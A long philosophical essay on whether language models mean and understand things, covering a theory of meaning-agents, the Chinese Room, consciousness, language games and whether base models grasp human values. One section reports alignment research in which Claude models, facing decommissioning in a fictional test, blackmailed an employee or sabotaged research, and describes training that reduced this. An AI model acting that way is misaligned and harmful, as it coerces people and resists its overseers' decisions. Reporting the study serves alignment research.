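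Any boundary between the table and the model would therefore fall somewhere within a single training run. That isn't absurd, since children also come to mean things gradually. The theory also allows for degrees, because objects become more concrete as they gain determinations. Pock and colleagues could say that the word-pair program is a meaning-agent with extremely abstract objects, but then calling a chatbot a meaning-agent tells us very little about it.

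### What does a model experience?

The definition of a meaning-agent offers one more way to rule out a table of counts. It requires one *experience* to pick out another, and a table presumably has no experiences. But it is hard to find a sense of "experience" in which a language model has experiences and the table doesn't.

Pock and colleagues say that tokens make up the model's "phenomenal world", and they put the phrase in quotation marks. If an experience has to be felt, nobody knows whether a model has any, and the theory depends on the question about mental states that it was supposed to replace. If an experience is anything related to other things of the same sort, tokens qualify, but so do the words in the table. The theory gives experiences no inner content, which suggests the second, weaker sense. In that sense, even the voltages in an AND-gate could count as experiences, since two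 inputs pick out an output.

The mapping might work better if the model's internal vectors, rather than its tokens, corresponded to experiences. In the couplet about the carrot, for example, we could say that the first line had picked out "rabbit" before the model wrote it. The theory could then allow for slips, because what a system has in mind, so to speak, could again differ from what it writes. But this change would not explain why a vector should count as an experience.

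### Can models give priority to a context?

In the paper's account of learning, an agent can form useful concepts only if it clearly gives priority to a context. Otherwise it may end up with "scattered, non-efficacious concepts". According to the appendix, language models fail to do this, partly because they have no *Umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as it matters to a particular animal. A tick's Umwelt, for example, consists of little more than the smell, warmth and skin of mammals.

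Together, these claims imply that a model's concepts are probably scattered and of little use. Yet the paper treats models as a source of insight into a whole society's concepts.

Pock and colleagues could reply that society sets the model's priorities. They write in their poster that both models and societies develop by "prioritizing some sign-object pairs over time", and training text does favour some pairs, since chickens in it cross roads far more often than they cross carpets. But this gives the model the same ranking for every occasion. To tell whether "date" means the fruit or the romantic engagement, an agent needs priorities that change with the situation.

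They could also accept that the model's concepts are scattered, because society's are too. That suits the comparison between models and societies, but it doesn't explain how a model gives a sensible answer to a particular question.

It seems better to drop the claim that models can't give priority to a context. In the poster's example, the prompt "stealing is" picks out two objects, "bad" through the concept of a common moral judgement and "taking others' property" through the concept of giving a definition. If we put "Dictionary entry:" in front, a current model will favour the definition. Its later layers similarly give "bat" different vectors in different sentences. Even a random choice can fix a context. If a model happens to continue "I have a date" with "with Tom at seven", those words become part of the next sign, and the rest of the text is likely to be about romance. The machine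 that explores all meanings at once is therefore a poor comparison for a model writing a text.

One can reply that the prompt settles the context in these cases, and that nothing matters to the model the way warmth matters to a tick. That difference is real, but the tick didn't choose what matters to it either. Responding differently in different contexts seems to be enough for a system to form useful concepts.

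The correction affects the rest of the theory, because Pock and colleagues say that only intentionality makes it possible to give priority to a context. If they are right, models that give priority to a context have some intentionality, and the concession in the appendix was unnecessary. Otherwise, the theory needs a new explanation of how people do it.

### Solipsism and the Turing test

Pock and colleagues expect critics to say that a model's output has only the meaning we ascribe to it. They answer that the same is true of humans. If we concluded that other people mean nothing, we would be solipsists, who accept no mind but their own. To avoid solipsism, they argue, we have to accept that the model means things too.

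Turing (1950) gave a similar answer to Geoffrey Jefferson, a surgeon who said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, you could be sure that a machine thinks only by being the machine, and you could be sure that another person thinks only by being that person. He said that instead of arguing about this, we usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

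This is a good reply to someone who demands certainty about other minds, but the objection about ascribed meaning doesn't demand certainty. We can be sure that the Scrabble tiles on the floor have only the meaning that readers give them, and this gives us no reason to doubt that the readers themselves mean things. Humans can't all get their meaning from others in this way, because a person needs a thought about something to ascribe a meaning to it. If that thought also got its content from somebody else's ascription, the other person's thought would need a further ascriber, and so on without end.

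Interpretationism supports a better version of the reply because it applies the same test to people and machines, namely whether beliefs and desires explain their behaviour well. It also excludes the word-pair program, because the counts completely explain its output. But Pock and colleagues can't easily use this version, because they wanted a theory that doesn't depend on whether models have beliefs and desires.

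Their last argument is that meaning appears in playing a language-game, and that language models uncontroversially pass the Turing test, "from as early as 2014". The program that made the news in 2014 was Eugene Goostman, which posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy and was not a language model. The claim was premature for language models in 2023 but is now true. According to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, a study published in 2026 was the first to test language models rigorously by Turing's method. In that study, people judged models given the right prompts to be human as often as they judged actual humans to be.

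A system that people mistake for a speaker may not be one, as Goostman showed. Turing also described a harder game, an oral examination on a sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the candidate answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the candidate replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Current chatbots can keep up such a conversation for a long time, whereas a word-pair program would fail at the first question. The appeal to language-games therefore distinguishes chatbots from the word-pair program much better than the theory's definitions do.

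It's less clear that the theory makes the model itself something that can mean things. Belshaw, in *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*, discusses the philosopher Pete Wolfendale's case against dismissing what models output. That title describes the position Pock and colleagues reach when they concede that models have no intentions. A chatbot's answer can be a move in the game because people can question it, rely on it and draw conclusions from it. This is a reason to think that the sentence means something, but it could do so even if the chatbot means nothing.

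### Adding a condition of function

The theory lacks a condition that distinguishes picking something out from merely being followed by it. One candidate is Lederman and Mahowald's requirement that a program reliably pass on the intelligibility of its training text. The word-pair program fails because it turns even good English into mostly nonsense. But a table that records sequences of a thousand words passes, since it mostly copies what it has seen. Lederman and Mahowald welcome this result because they want to explain how copies can be meaningful, but a theory of agents that mean things should not count photocopiers among them.

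A condition based on selected function, of the kind that Millikan and others use, would do more. We could say that a concept connects a sign with an object only if it is an internal state that

- can change with the context while the sign stays the same,
- helps the system to select the object, and
- exists because it tracked that context in the past, so that evolution or learning kept it.

Suppose a model has a state that is active when the text is about food and makes the model continue "date" with "palm" instead of "night". If training kept the state for that reason, it is a concept. The word-pair program and the transformer with no layers have no such state, because nothing in them responds to earlier words. The thousand-word table responds to earlier words, but it stores every sequence separately and has no state for what the sequences about food have in common. Judging by the experiments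 on rhymes and taxis, language models probably meet the first two conditions for many contexts, but those experiments don't show whether they meet the third.

This repair also allows for mistakes, because the food state might become active when a friend is talking about romance. And it doesn't require us to decide whether a model has experiences, since a state can have a function whether or not it feels like anything.

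The repaired theory is much less general, however. We would have to look inside a system, and into its past, before calling it a meaning-agent. Some ordinary experiences would no longer count. If the smell of chlorine happens to remind Nora of a childhood dentist, one experience picks out another, but the connection may have no function. A model's objects would also no longer all be tokens, because a state that training kept for tracking a taxi's position is about the taxi. Millikan's theory would then provide most of the explanation, and the theory of meaning-agents would add an account of how contexts pass between people and become concepts.

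The social totality is the hardest case for the repaired theory. Evolution shaped animals and training shaped models, but it's unclear what process selected a whole society's concepts, or what the society uses them for. Some customs may have spread because they helped the groups that had them, and others may have survived by accident or because they served a powerful few. If the social totality doesn't qualify as a meaning-agent, Pock and colleagues can no longer say that models mean things in the way societies do, and their claims about morality depend on that comparison.

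## Does meaning require consciousness, a body or a shared way of life?

Some philosophers think we can't settle whether a model means anything by looking for functions and intentions inside it or in its training history, because a system could have all the right internal states and still mean nothing. They think it would also have to be conscious, or have a body and a life that can go badly, or belong to a community whose members answer to one another for what they say. A text-trained chatbot appears to meet none of these conditions. But something required for understanding need not be required for sentence meaning, so we have to ask which of our four questions each condition applies to.

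### The Chinese Room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but such a program could answer that he didn't. Some researchers held that the program literally understood the story.

To test whether a computer could understand a language just by running a program, Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined doing the program's work himself. He knows no Chinese. He sits in a locked room with a large stock of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English, and people outside pass him more Chinese. The rules tell him which symbols to pass back, identifying each symbol only by its shape. Unknown to him, the papers coming in are stories and questions, and the papers going out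 are answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for a computer to understand Chinese, because he has everything the program could give a computer and still doesn't understand any Chinese.

The argument draws on a distinction between intrinsic and borrowed intentionality (aboutness). According to Searle, a thought about a hamburger has its aboutness intrinsically, while a written sentence about a hamburger borrows its aboutness from people. He thinks computers have only the borrowed kind, which exists "solely in the minds" of their programmers and users.

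Even if Searle is right, the sentences that leave the room still have meaning. They are in Chinese, and a sentence stating that the man in the story ate the burned hamburger would be false, even if its meaning is borrowed from people who speak Chinese. The argument is about whether the system understands, and whether anything inside it is about hamburgers.

### Who is supposed to understand?

The most common objection, which Searle calls the systems reply, is that the whole system of man, rule book and notes might understand Chinese even if the man in the room does not. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, outside the room. The entire system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means.

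This assumes that a person understands whatever any system inside the person understands. Jack Copeland disagrees, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. He points out that parts of our brains may solve the equations that let us catch a cricket ball, though most of us couldn't solve them. David Cole adds that if somebody asks the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast, the answers won't describe Searle. If anyone understands those questions, it isn't Searle, so his failure to understand Chinese is weak evidence that nothing in the room understands it.

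The scenario may also mislead us by its scale. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. For a model with a billion parameters, a person doing one operation a second by hand would need about sixty years to produce a single token. Paul and Patricia Churchland compare Searle to somebody who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and decides that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce such waves, but they oscillate far too slowly to be visible.

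None of this shows that the room *does* understand, and Searle complains that his opponents' only reason for thinking so is that its answers are good. That was a fair complaint in 1980. Researchers can now change a model's internal state for a taxi's position and see it choose a different turn, so the evidence includes what the state does as well as how good the answers are. Searle would say that such states are only more formal symbols, and that form is not enough for meaning. But a running program is also a physical process. David Chalmers parodies Searle's argument by reasoning that recipes are purely formal and form is not enough for crumbliness, so following a recipe can't produce a crumbly cake.

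According to the robot reply, the computer needs a camera and limbs. Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and just has more symbols to handle. In Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, Robert Wright argues that models which process images have made this answer out of date, since a user can point a phone at an apple and get its name, a description and some ideas for dessert. Searle could reply that a photograph reaches the model as numbers. But his ignorance inside the robot is no better evidence against understanding than it was in the room. A tiny observer inside a human skull, seeing only pulses from the optic nerve, wouldn't know that they came from an apple either.

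Searle allowed that Martians with a different chemistry might understand, and so might a manufactured machine, if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He didn't say what those powers are. His 1980 paper hardly mentions consciousness, but by 2010 he was saying that its conclusion was about consciousness as well as intentionality.

### Does aboutness come from experience?

Negro (2024), in *Consciousness and Content*, distinguishes philosophers who think that consciousness and content are independent from those who think that consciousness depends on content. A third group thinks that content depends on consciousness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* describes as a "consciousness first" approach. On a strong version, a state is about something because of what it is like to be in it, as when a visual experience presents a blue cup, and everything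 else that is about cups gets its aboutness from such experiences. Terry Horgan takes this to be the real lesson of the Chinese Room.

Supporters of this theory can point out that its rivals struggle with Quine's puzzle about rabbits and undetached rabbit-parts. The puzzle arises for internal states too, since it is hard to see how a state's causes or function could make it about one rather than the other. Yet when we think about a rabbit, it seems perfectly clear to us that we are thinking about the animal. But this sense of clarity helps only if it is itself about rabbits and not rabbit-parts, which is what we were trying to explain.

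The theory also has trouble with processes in us that we never experience. Edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex can misrepresent an edge, yet we are never aware of these cells. Searle tries to allow for unconscious states by counting those that could become conscious, but nobody can become aware of a single cell's activity by trying. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on the Chinese Room gives a stranger case, in which you hear the question "What's the sum of 5 and 7?" and answer "12", but your conscious experience is of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. Most people would probably say that you understood the question, though Horgan could say that you misunderstood it and answered correctly by luck.

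If the theory is correct, a model without experience has no internal states that are about anything, and presumably it can't mean anything by its words. Its sentences could still borrow their meaning from conscious speakers. The theory alone doesn't show that models lack content, since we would also need to know whether they have experiences. Lindsey distinguishes access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning and report, from phenomenal consciousness, or raw experience. His experiments with inserted concepts arguably provide some evidence of access consciousness in models, but he says they have no direct bearing on phenomenal consciousness, which is the kind the theory requires.

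Consciousness has a better claim to be part of understanding. Masi (2026), in *No Consciousness?*, ties semantic understanding to it, while accepting that human feedback overcomes some aspects of the symbol grounding problem for language models. In reply, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Understanding without Consciousness*, distinguish the structure of a meaning from conscious access to it, and argue that understanding doesn't require conscious access. Wright similarly distinguishes understanding from the experience of understanding. People can have either without the other. Students often feel that they have followed a proof and then can't reproduce it, while somebody half asleep may follow directions perfectly without any feeling of insight. A teacher who asks whether a pupil has understood usually wants to know what the pupil can do. So a chatbot that has no experiences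 lacks something that normally accompanies understanding in us, but it might still have most of what we mean when we ask whether it understands.

### Copying hieroglyphs

Krzanowski (2025) argues in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* that being conscious would not be enough for a chatbot's words to mean anything to it. He imagines a person carefully copying Egyptian hieroglyphs. The copier is conscious and draws each sign on purpose, but doesn't know what the signs stand for and isn't telling anybody anything.

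The example counts against the view that a conscious system must mean what it writes. A conscious chatbot might experience its tokens as the copier experiences the hieroglyphs, as shapes to put in the right order. Krzanowski concludes more broadly that consciousness doesn't guarantee any semantic content, but the example doesn't support this, because the copier still has thoughts about the pen, the paper and the shapes of the signs. The story shows that a person's experiences may be about something other than what the signs mean, but it doesn't show that a person could have experiences about nothing. Horgan could therefore accept everything in it.

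Krzanowski also says an Egyptologist imposes the meaning on the finished copy. But an accurate copy of a king's name still names that king, just as the photocopied "Shakespeare" still names the poet.

Krzanowski thinks the copier lacks a commitment to how things are. A system that understands must be able to get things wrong by its own standards and, in principle, to recognise that it has. One possible reason for a system to care about its mistakes is that they harm it.

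### A body and something to lose

On one view, words mean something only to a creature for which things can go well or badly. Poison matters to an animal that could die of it, but a chatbot loses nothing if its bad advice about mushrooms poisons a user. John Haugeland held that genuine semantics requires a kind of commitment in how one lives, which he was willing to call love. Ziemke has suggested that a robot might ground emotion and meaning if it had several layers of systems for regulating its own body.

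Having a body could matter in two ways. It lets a creature sense and handle things, and it gives the creature something to lose.

People blind from birth use colour words competently, so a speaker can use a word without having the sense one would expect it to require. Helen Keller, deaf and blind from early childhood, learned English through her hands. These cases make it hard to name a particular kind of contact with the world that a speaker must have. They don't prove that a speaker could do without every sense at once, because a speaker may be able to do without one sense only when others remain.

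Many current models have some contact with the world beyond text, because they process images and some control robots. A robot with a camera can check whether a tomato is red, which a person blind from birth can't do without help. Yet most of us are much surer that the blind person means something by "red" than that the robot does. So our judgment can't be based on the ability to detect red things, and if a body matters, it probably matters because of what the creature has to lose.

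Having something to lose is hard to define. A robot vacuum cleaner monitors its battery and returns to its charger before the battery runs out. If this kind of self-regulation is enough, engineers have already built machines with something at stake, and could easily connect one to a language model. If it isn't enough, because a flat battery doesn't feel bad to the vacuum cleaner, then the condition is about consciousness. An intermediate requirement might be that a system constantly rebuilds itself, as a living cell does. A bacterium would then qualify while a talking robot would not, and we would still need to know why a speaker has to rebuild itself to mean anything by "Madrid".

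A further problem for the view that meaning requires stakes is that people often talk about things that don't affect them. A retired astronomer who remarks that one of Jupiter's moons has volcanoes has nothing to gain or lose by it. A defender could reply that a speaker needs stakes in something, though not in every topic, but then the stakes don't explain what "volcano" means. They might explain why the astronomer wants to be right. Wanting something is part of having an intention, and speaker meaning depends on intentions, so the condition is most plausible for speaker meaning. Having stakes may also affect how fully somebody understands a few words. People who have never felt pain, for example, can use the word "pain" correctly but seem not to know something about it. The condition is less plausible as a test of whether an internal state is about something, because a state with a selected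 function can be wrong without the error being bad for anybody.

### Language games

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that a word gets its meaning from its place in an activity, not from anything inside the speaker. In one of his examples, a builder calls "Slab!" and an assistant brings one. Bringing a pillar would be a mistake in this activity, and the builder would say so. Wittgenstein called such activities, together with the words used in them, language-games.

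Another of Wittgenstein's examples suggests that facts about a speaker alone might not determine what the speaker means. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil continues correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that this is going on in the same way. The earlier answers fit the rule "add 2", but they also fit "add 2 up to 1000 and then add 4". Many of Wittgenstein's readers conclude that no fact about the pupil alone determines which rule the pupil was following, and that there is a right way to continue only because other people share a practice of adding and correct those who depart from it. If so, we couldn't find out what a model means by examining its weights, however thoroughly.

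The Wittgensteinian view that meaning is use does not obviously count against models, because chatbots now have a place in many of our activities. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton gives the example of a user who asks what Paris is known for, gets an answer about the Eiffel Tower, and explains that the question was about Paris, Texas. The model then outputs an apology and a description of the Texan town. The user can draw conclusions from this answer, dispute it, or plan a trip by it, just as if a travel agent had written it. The view therefore favours the models on sentence meaning. It is harder to say whether the chatbot is itself a participant in these activities.

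### Who answers for a chatbot's mistake?

According to the philosopher Robert Brandom, speakers keep track of one another's commitments. Someone who asserts that the bank opens on Sundays commits themselves to its being true. The hearer may rely on the claim, repeat it and ask for reasons, and the speaker owes them an apology or an excuse if the bank turns out to be closed. On this view, something that can't take on commitments can't assert anything.

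Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, asks who is committed when a chatbot seems to make an assertion. He imagines a future assistant, Alexa 2.0, that goes on learning from its owner after the sale. It outputs that a film starts at eight, but that is the time in Hong Kong and the owner is in Amsterdam. Several philosophers hold that a chatbot speaks on behalf of the people or company behind it. Löhr agrees when the owner orders chocolate through Alexa and gets socks, because the order was with Amazon, which must put it right. But he thinks it would be out of place to resent Amazon for the wrong film time, because Amazon sold a device that needs to learn, the device isn't faulty, and no engineer could have predicted or prevented that particular sentence. The owner seems to be owed something that nobody seems to owe, which Löhr calls a speech act responsibility gap.

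He thinks we must therefore either broaden our idea of responsibility to cover chatbots, which he prefers, or deny that they perform speech acts and admit that we have no words for what they do.

The gap may be smaller than he suggests, because companies can take responsibility for things they don't control in detail, as dog owners do. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay compensation for what its website's chatbot had told a customer about fares. The airline hadn't predicted what the chatbot would say, but the tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

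Löhr's second option is also less mysterious than he makes it sound. If an unsigned note on a cinema door reads "The film starts at eight" and the film starts at nine, the note is false, even if we never find anyone to blame. We can likewise describe a chatbot's output as a sentence that is true or false and that people may reasonably rely on, without deciding whether the chatbot has asserted it.

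### Can a chatbot become a player?

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that chatbots can't be players on the present arrangements, however capable they become. He describes conversation with them as a new type of language-game in which the human side does all the normative work:

- Only the receiver enforces standards of correctness.
- Only human beings are accountable.
- What an output counts as depends entirely on how people take it up.

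Fenoglio accepts that models can monitor and report on their own states to some extent, but says this doesn't matter. He argues that to undertake a commitment, a participant must have a position in a practice where others can challenge it, penalise it and stop taking its word. He deliberately makes this a test that no behaviour could pass, but leaves open whether future institutions might give an artificial system such a position.

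The first item on the list is factually doubtful, because current chatbots often point out users' errors, and programmers have one model check another's code and send it back. Fenoglio can reply that these corrections count only because people treat them as corrections. But if a speaker's status depends so completely on how others treat the speaker, the test seems to wrongly exclude some people. Courts have often refused to hear the testimony of enslaved people, who nevertheless meant what they said. The natural answer is that enslaved people held one another to their word, whatever the courts did. That seems right, but it means that a community doesn't need permission from outsiders to count as one. We would then have to ask whether a group of chatbots that challenged and corrected one another could also be a community, which depends partly on how they behave.

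Leighton takes a more moderate position. He distinguishes being sensitive to norms from being responsible to them, and thinks models are only sensitive to them. If a user points out that Australia's capital is Canberra, not Sydney, the model outputs an apology and the right answer, but it may make the same mistake in the next conversation. Leighton concludes that the model never took responsibility for the claim. He argues that stored notes from earlier conversations wouldn't change this, because looking up an old statement is different from feeling bound by it. Models do differ from most adults in this respect, but it is less clear that forgetting is a sign of the difference, since a person with severe amnesia may sincerely withdraw a claim and repeat it an hour later.

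Leighton gives a reason not to make responsibility a condition on meaning. He argues against Grice that a two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" communicates without complicated intentions. The same child isn't responsible to norms in Leighton's sense either. If the child points at a cat and says "doggy", adults will correct the child, but nobody thinks the child owes them an apology. Fenoglio could say that the child, unlike a chatbot, is on the way to becoming a full player. But the child already means something by "doggy", years before anyone will hold the child responsible for it. Being answerable for one's words may be necessary for asserting things in Brandom's sense, but it doesn't seem necessary for meaning something by them.

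## Do models already grasp human values, as the theory says?

A chatbot that means something by "fair" need not be fair. But Pock and colleagues think their theory of meaning also tells us something about a model's values, and gives developers a reason to be wary of the training they use to make models behave well. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Values such as fairness are social objects, made up of everything a society's members connect with them.
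2. Text is a very good record of those connections.
3. A base model, which has had only pre-training, has learned the patterns in that text.
4. So a base model already grasps morality "in concept".
5. Training it to be moral therefore doesn't give values to an empty machine. It "chisels away" moral systems that were already there and leaves the values of the trainers.

Grasping a value as a concept means grasping all the ideas connected to it, including those that conflict. For fairness, these would include competing ideas of what a fair share is and Nietzsche's theory that the oppressed made fairness a virtue. Pock and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings makes a model "forget" this history.

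Pock and colleagues imagine a model that outputs that there is nothing wrong with helping a friend spread fake news. Most developers would call this a mistake and retrain the model. Pock and colleagues suggest we might first read the output as a sign of a moral system that exists in society, presumably one that puts loyalty to friends above accuracy.

Even if the first four steps are right, what people associate with fairness doesn't tell us what is fair. Pock and colleagues infer from the varied histories of values that nobody can give a single coherent account of any of them. But the concept of heat also has a messy history, yet physicists agree about what heat is. Someone who believes in moral facts could say that the social object "fairness" consists of people's beliefs about fairness, many of them false, and that removing a false one might be no great loss.

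### Two kinds of pluralism

Pock and colleagues distinguish two ways for a model to reflect more than one value. Pluralism in content means several values, each with one fixed meaning. A developer aims for this when training a model to be fair, kind and honest, with one approved idea of each. Pluralism in concept means several values that keep their conflicting meanings. If a user asks whether it is fair for the eldest child to inherit the farm, a model with pluralism in content applies its one standard of fairness, while a model with pluralism in concept can apply several and identify who holds them and why.

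They think base models are already close to pluralism in concept, but accept that a useful product needs some alignment. For this they prefer Constitutional AI, in which developers write down principles and the model uses them to criticise and revise its own replies, because human raters bring in unstated biases. They say a constitution could contain any principles, because the model already understands them in concept.

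The advantage of a constitution over ratings seems to be openness rather than pluralism. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out "Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior", so it reflects the trainers' values just as ratings reflect the raters'. But anyone can read a constitution and object to a sentence in it, which is hard to do with a hundred thousand ratings.

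### Whose morality does text record?

Pock and colleagues admit that cultures with strong oral traditions are outweighed by others in the training text, and that the society behind the text is unjust, which they call "certainly grounds for alignment". This weakens their case more than they acknowledge, because if a base model overstates the views of people who write a lot, the views that post-training removes have no special claim to be humanity's.

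Text is also a better record of what people say they value than of how they act. Pock and colleagues see this as partly an advantage, because people have done horrible things in the name of good values, so the written ideals are a better guide than the deeds. Even if they are right, a base model has then learned a society's ideals and excuses rather than the morality its people practise.

### Moral concepts inside base models

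There is decent evidence for the fourth step. Moral foundations theory, from psychology, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), Yu, Yi and colleagues looked for these five in seven base models and their post-trained versions. They gave each model about 200 short scenarios per foundation, then subtracted its average internal state for the other foundations from its average for one. The result is a direction in the model's internal numbers. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with that foundation lay further along the direction than a comparison set.

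The posts did so for all five foundations in all seven base models. This was a weak test, since a direction passed if it told the two sets apart slightly better than chance. More impressively, adding a direction to a model's internal state shifted its answers to a moral questionnaire towards the corresponding foundation in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. Post-training strengthened some of the directions and weakened others, but all five were there before it began. So base models seem to have moral concepts, at least in the sense of internal states that distinguish moral concerns and affect what the model outputs.

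### Knowing that it is blackmail

Pock and colleagues write that base models are "already aligned to human values", but they add "in concept" in brackets, which withdraws most of the claim. A model can understand human values without holding them. A con artist, for example, needs to understand trust very well, and a base model has learned from the villains in its training text as well as the heroes.

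Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give a good example of the difference in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude models in fictional dilemmas, including one in which an AI system reads company emails and discovers that an employee called Kyle is about to decommission it and is having an affair. Models that chose to blackmail him often produced reasoning that acknowledged the problem. One model applied the concept correctly, writing that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", but it called this an ethical grey area and went ahead because the stakes were high.

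The researchers also found that models trained on documents about Claude's constitution gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". A model can apparently learn what a set of values requires without adopting it. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) likewise found that, in dilemmas about whether to report a crime, models' judgments of what is right, their predictions of what people would do and their own decisions differed.

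### Do reasons work better than examples?

Kutasov and colleagues looked for training that would stop the blackmail and also improve behaviour elsewhere. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on several kinds of text and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime.

| Further training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
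| About 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| More examples with reasons (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a *user* who faces a dilemma (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

In the advice conversations in the last row, the AI isn't in a dilemma and has nothing to decline, yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the tests. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate, broader audit of its behaviour, whereas training on dilemmas like those in the tests had improved test scores without a matching improvement on audits. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to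 19%, though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

More than the reasons varied, because a Claude model had also rewritten every piece of advice to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step the rate was 19%, so the quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. The tests cover only a few fictional situations, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. Still, this is good evidence that teaching principles can change behavior more widely than teaching examples.

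This result supports Pock and colleagues' preference for written principles, since a few million tokens of advice could hardly have such a wide effect on a model that didn't already have the concepts. But the explanation that Kutasov and colleagues favour for the original blackmail counts against leaving a base model's values alone. They think that where post-training had not covered a situation, the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about how AIs behave, most likely from science fiction.

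### Does post-training narrow a model's views?

To test the claim that alignment removes something from a model, we need to measure what was there before. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) lists three things that researchers mean by a pluralist model: it presents the full range of reasonable answers, it can adopt a particular perspective when asked, or it gives different answers in the same proportions as a population does. A model with pluralism in concept should be able to do all three.

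The third is the easiest to measure. Jared Moore, one of the theory's three authors, later helped to test it. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to 1,000 opinion questions from international surveys with people's answers. The scores below measure how far the two diverge, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Model | Before post-training | After |
|---|---|---|
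| Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) | 0.094 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 (14 billion) | 0.088 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.108 | 0.163 |

All three base models were much closer to people. The comparison makes them look a little closer than they were, because they gave only about half of their probability to valid answers and the researchers ignored the rest.

Base models did worse on a broader test. In *SimBench* (2025), Hu, Baumann and colleagues used 20 sets of human answers, some of them to moral dilemmas, and asked 45 models to predict how a group had responded. A score of 100 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than assuming that people choose every option equally often. If 80% of people would divert a runaway train, a model that predicts 70% scores about 67. The best base model averaged 15.9, and the best model of any kind 40.8. Newer models may do better, but these base models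 were far from a faithful record of what people think. They probably scored low partly because base models are bad at following instructions.

In the same study, across 13 pairs of models, post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and on the most divisive questions post-training made the predictions worse. The leading models also lost about 10 points when predicting the answers of people with a given level of religious practice, but only about 1 point for men or women. These models had been post-trained, so the result doesn't show whether the training text or post-training caused the losses.

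*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared post-trained models with Reddit users on 1,618 real dilemmas. The models' ten most frequent values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for the users' ten most frequent. This study also lacked base models for comparison, so we can't say that post-training caused the difference.

### How a small majority becomes a large one

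The mathematics of reward training gives a reason to expect narrowing. Suppose that answer A earns slightly more reward than answer B. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, use a standard result that implies

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(βΔ)

where Δ is the difference in reward, and β is larger when training does less to hold the model to its starting point. If the model begins at 50% for each answer and Δ is 0.1, then A rises to 73% when β is 10, and to over 99% when β is 50. A slight preference among raters can therefore turn into near-unanimity in the model.

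Experiments support this. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained base models on mixtures of two groups' majority opinions, such as 70% from one political party and 30% from the other. On questions covered in training, the models favoured the larger group by more than its share of the data with all five sequences of training methods. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed close to the original proportions.

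But a model may keep its concepts even when training narrows its answers. Dierking and colleagues trained three models to favor one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism. The models then chose that side almost every time, even on topics left out of training. They also became worse at taking the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer identify which of two answers expressed it. The researchers then gave one of the models, Llama 3.1, a little practice at identifying the answers. Its success rates at identifying them and at taking either side rose from near zero to over 90%, while its usual answers stayed mostly the same. The two tasks used similarly worded questions, which may explain some of the recovery, but its speed still suggests that the original training had made the concept hard to use more than it had erased it.

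Human ratings may also not be the main cause. In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues followed models through post-training and found that the first stage, training on example replies, largely set their stances. When a Llama model was trained on one collection of chatbot conversations, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly very early on. The later stage, which uses preferences between replies, usually changed stances less, because the preferred and rejected replies in standard collections express nearly the same values. That stage did shift the models' stances when the researchers built a collection in which the preferred and rejected replies expressed different values.

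Some findings suggest that the loss is even smaller. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) reports that the variety of arguments models give for each value stays about the same after alignment or falls slightly. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026) found that models trained to preserve variety did no better on tests of moral reasoning than models trained only to maximise reward, though a model can reason well from a single point of view.

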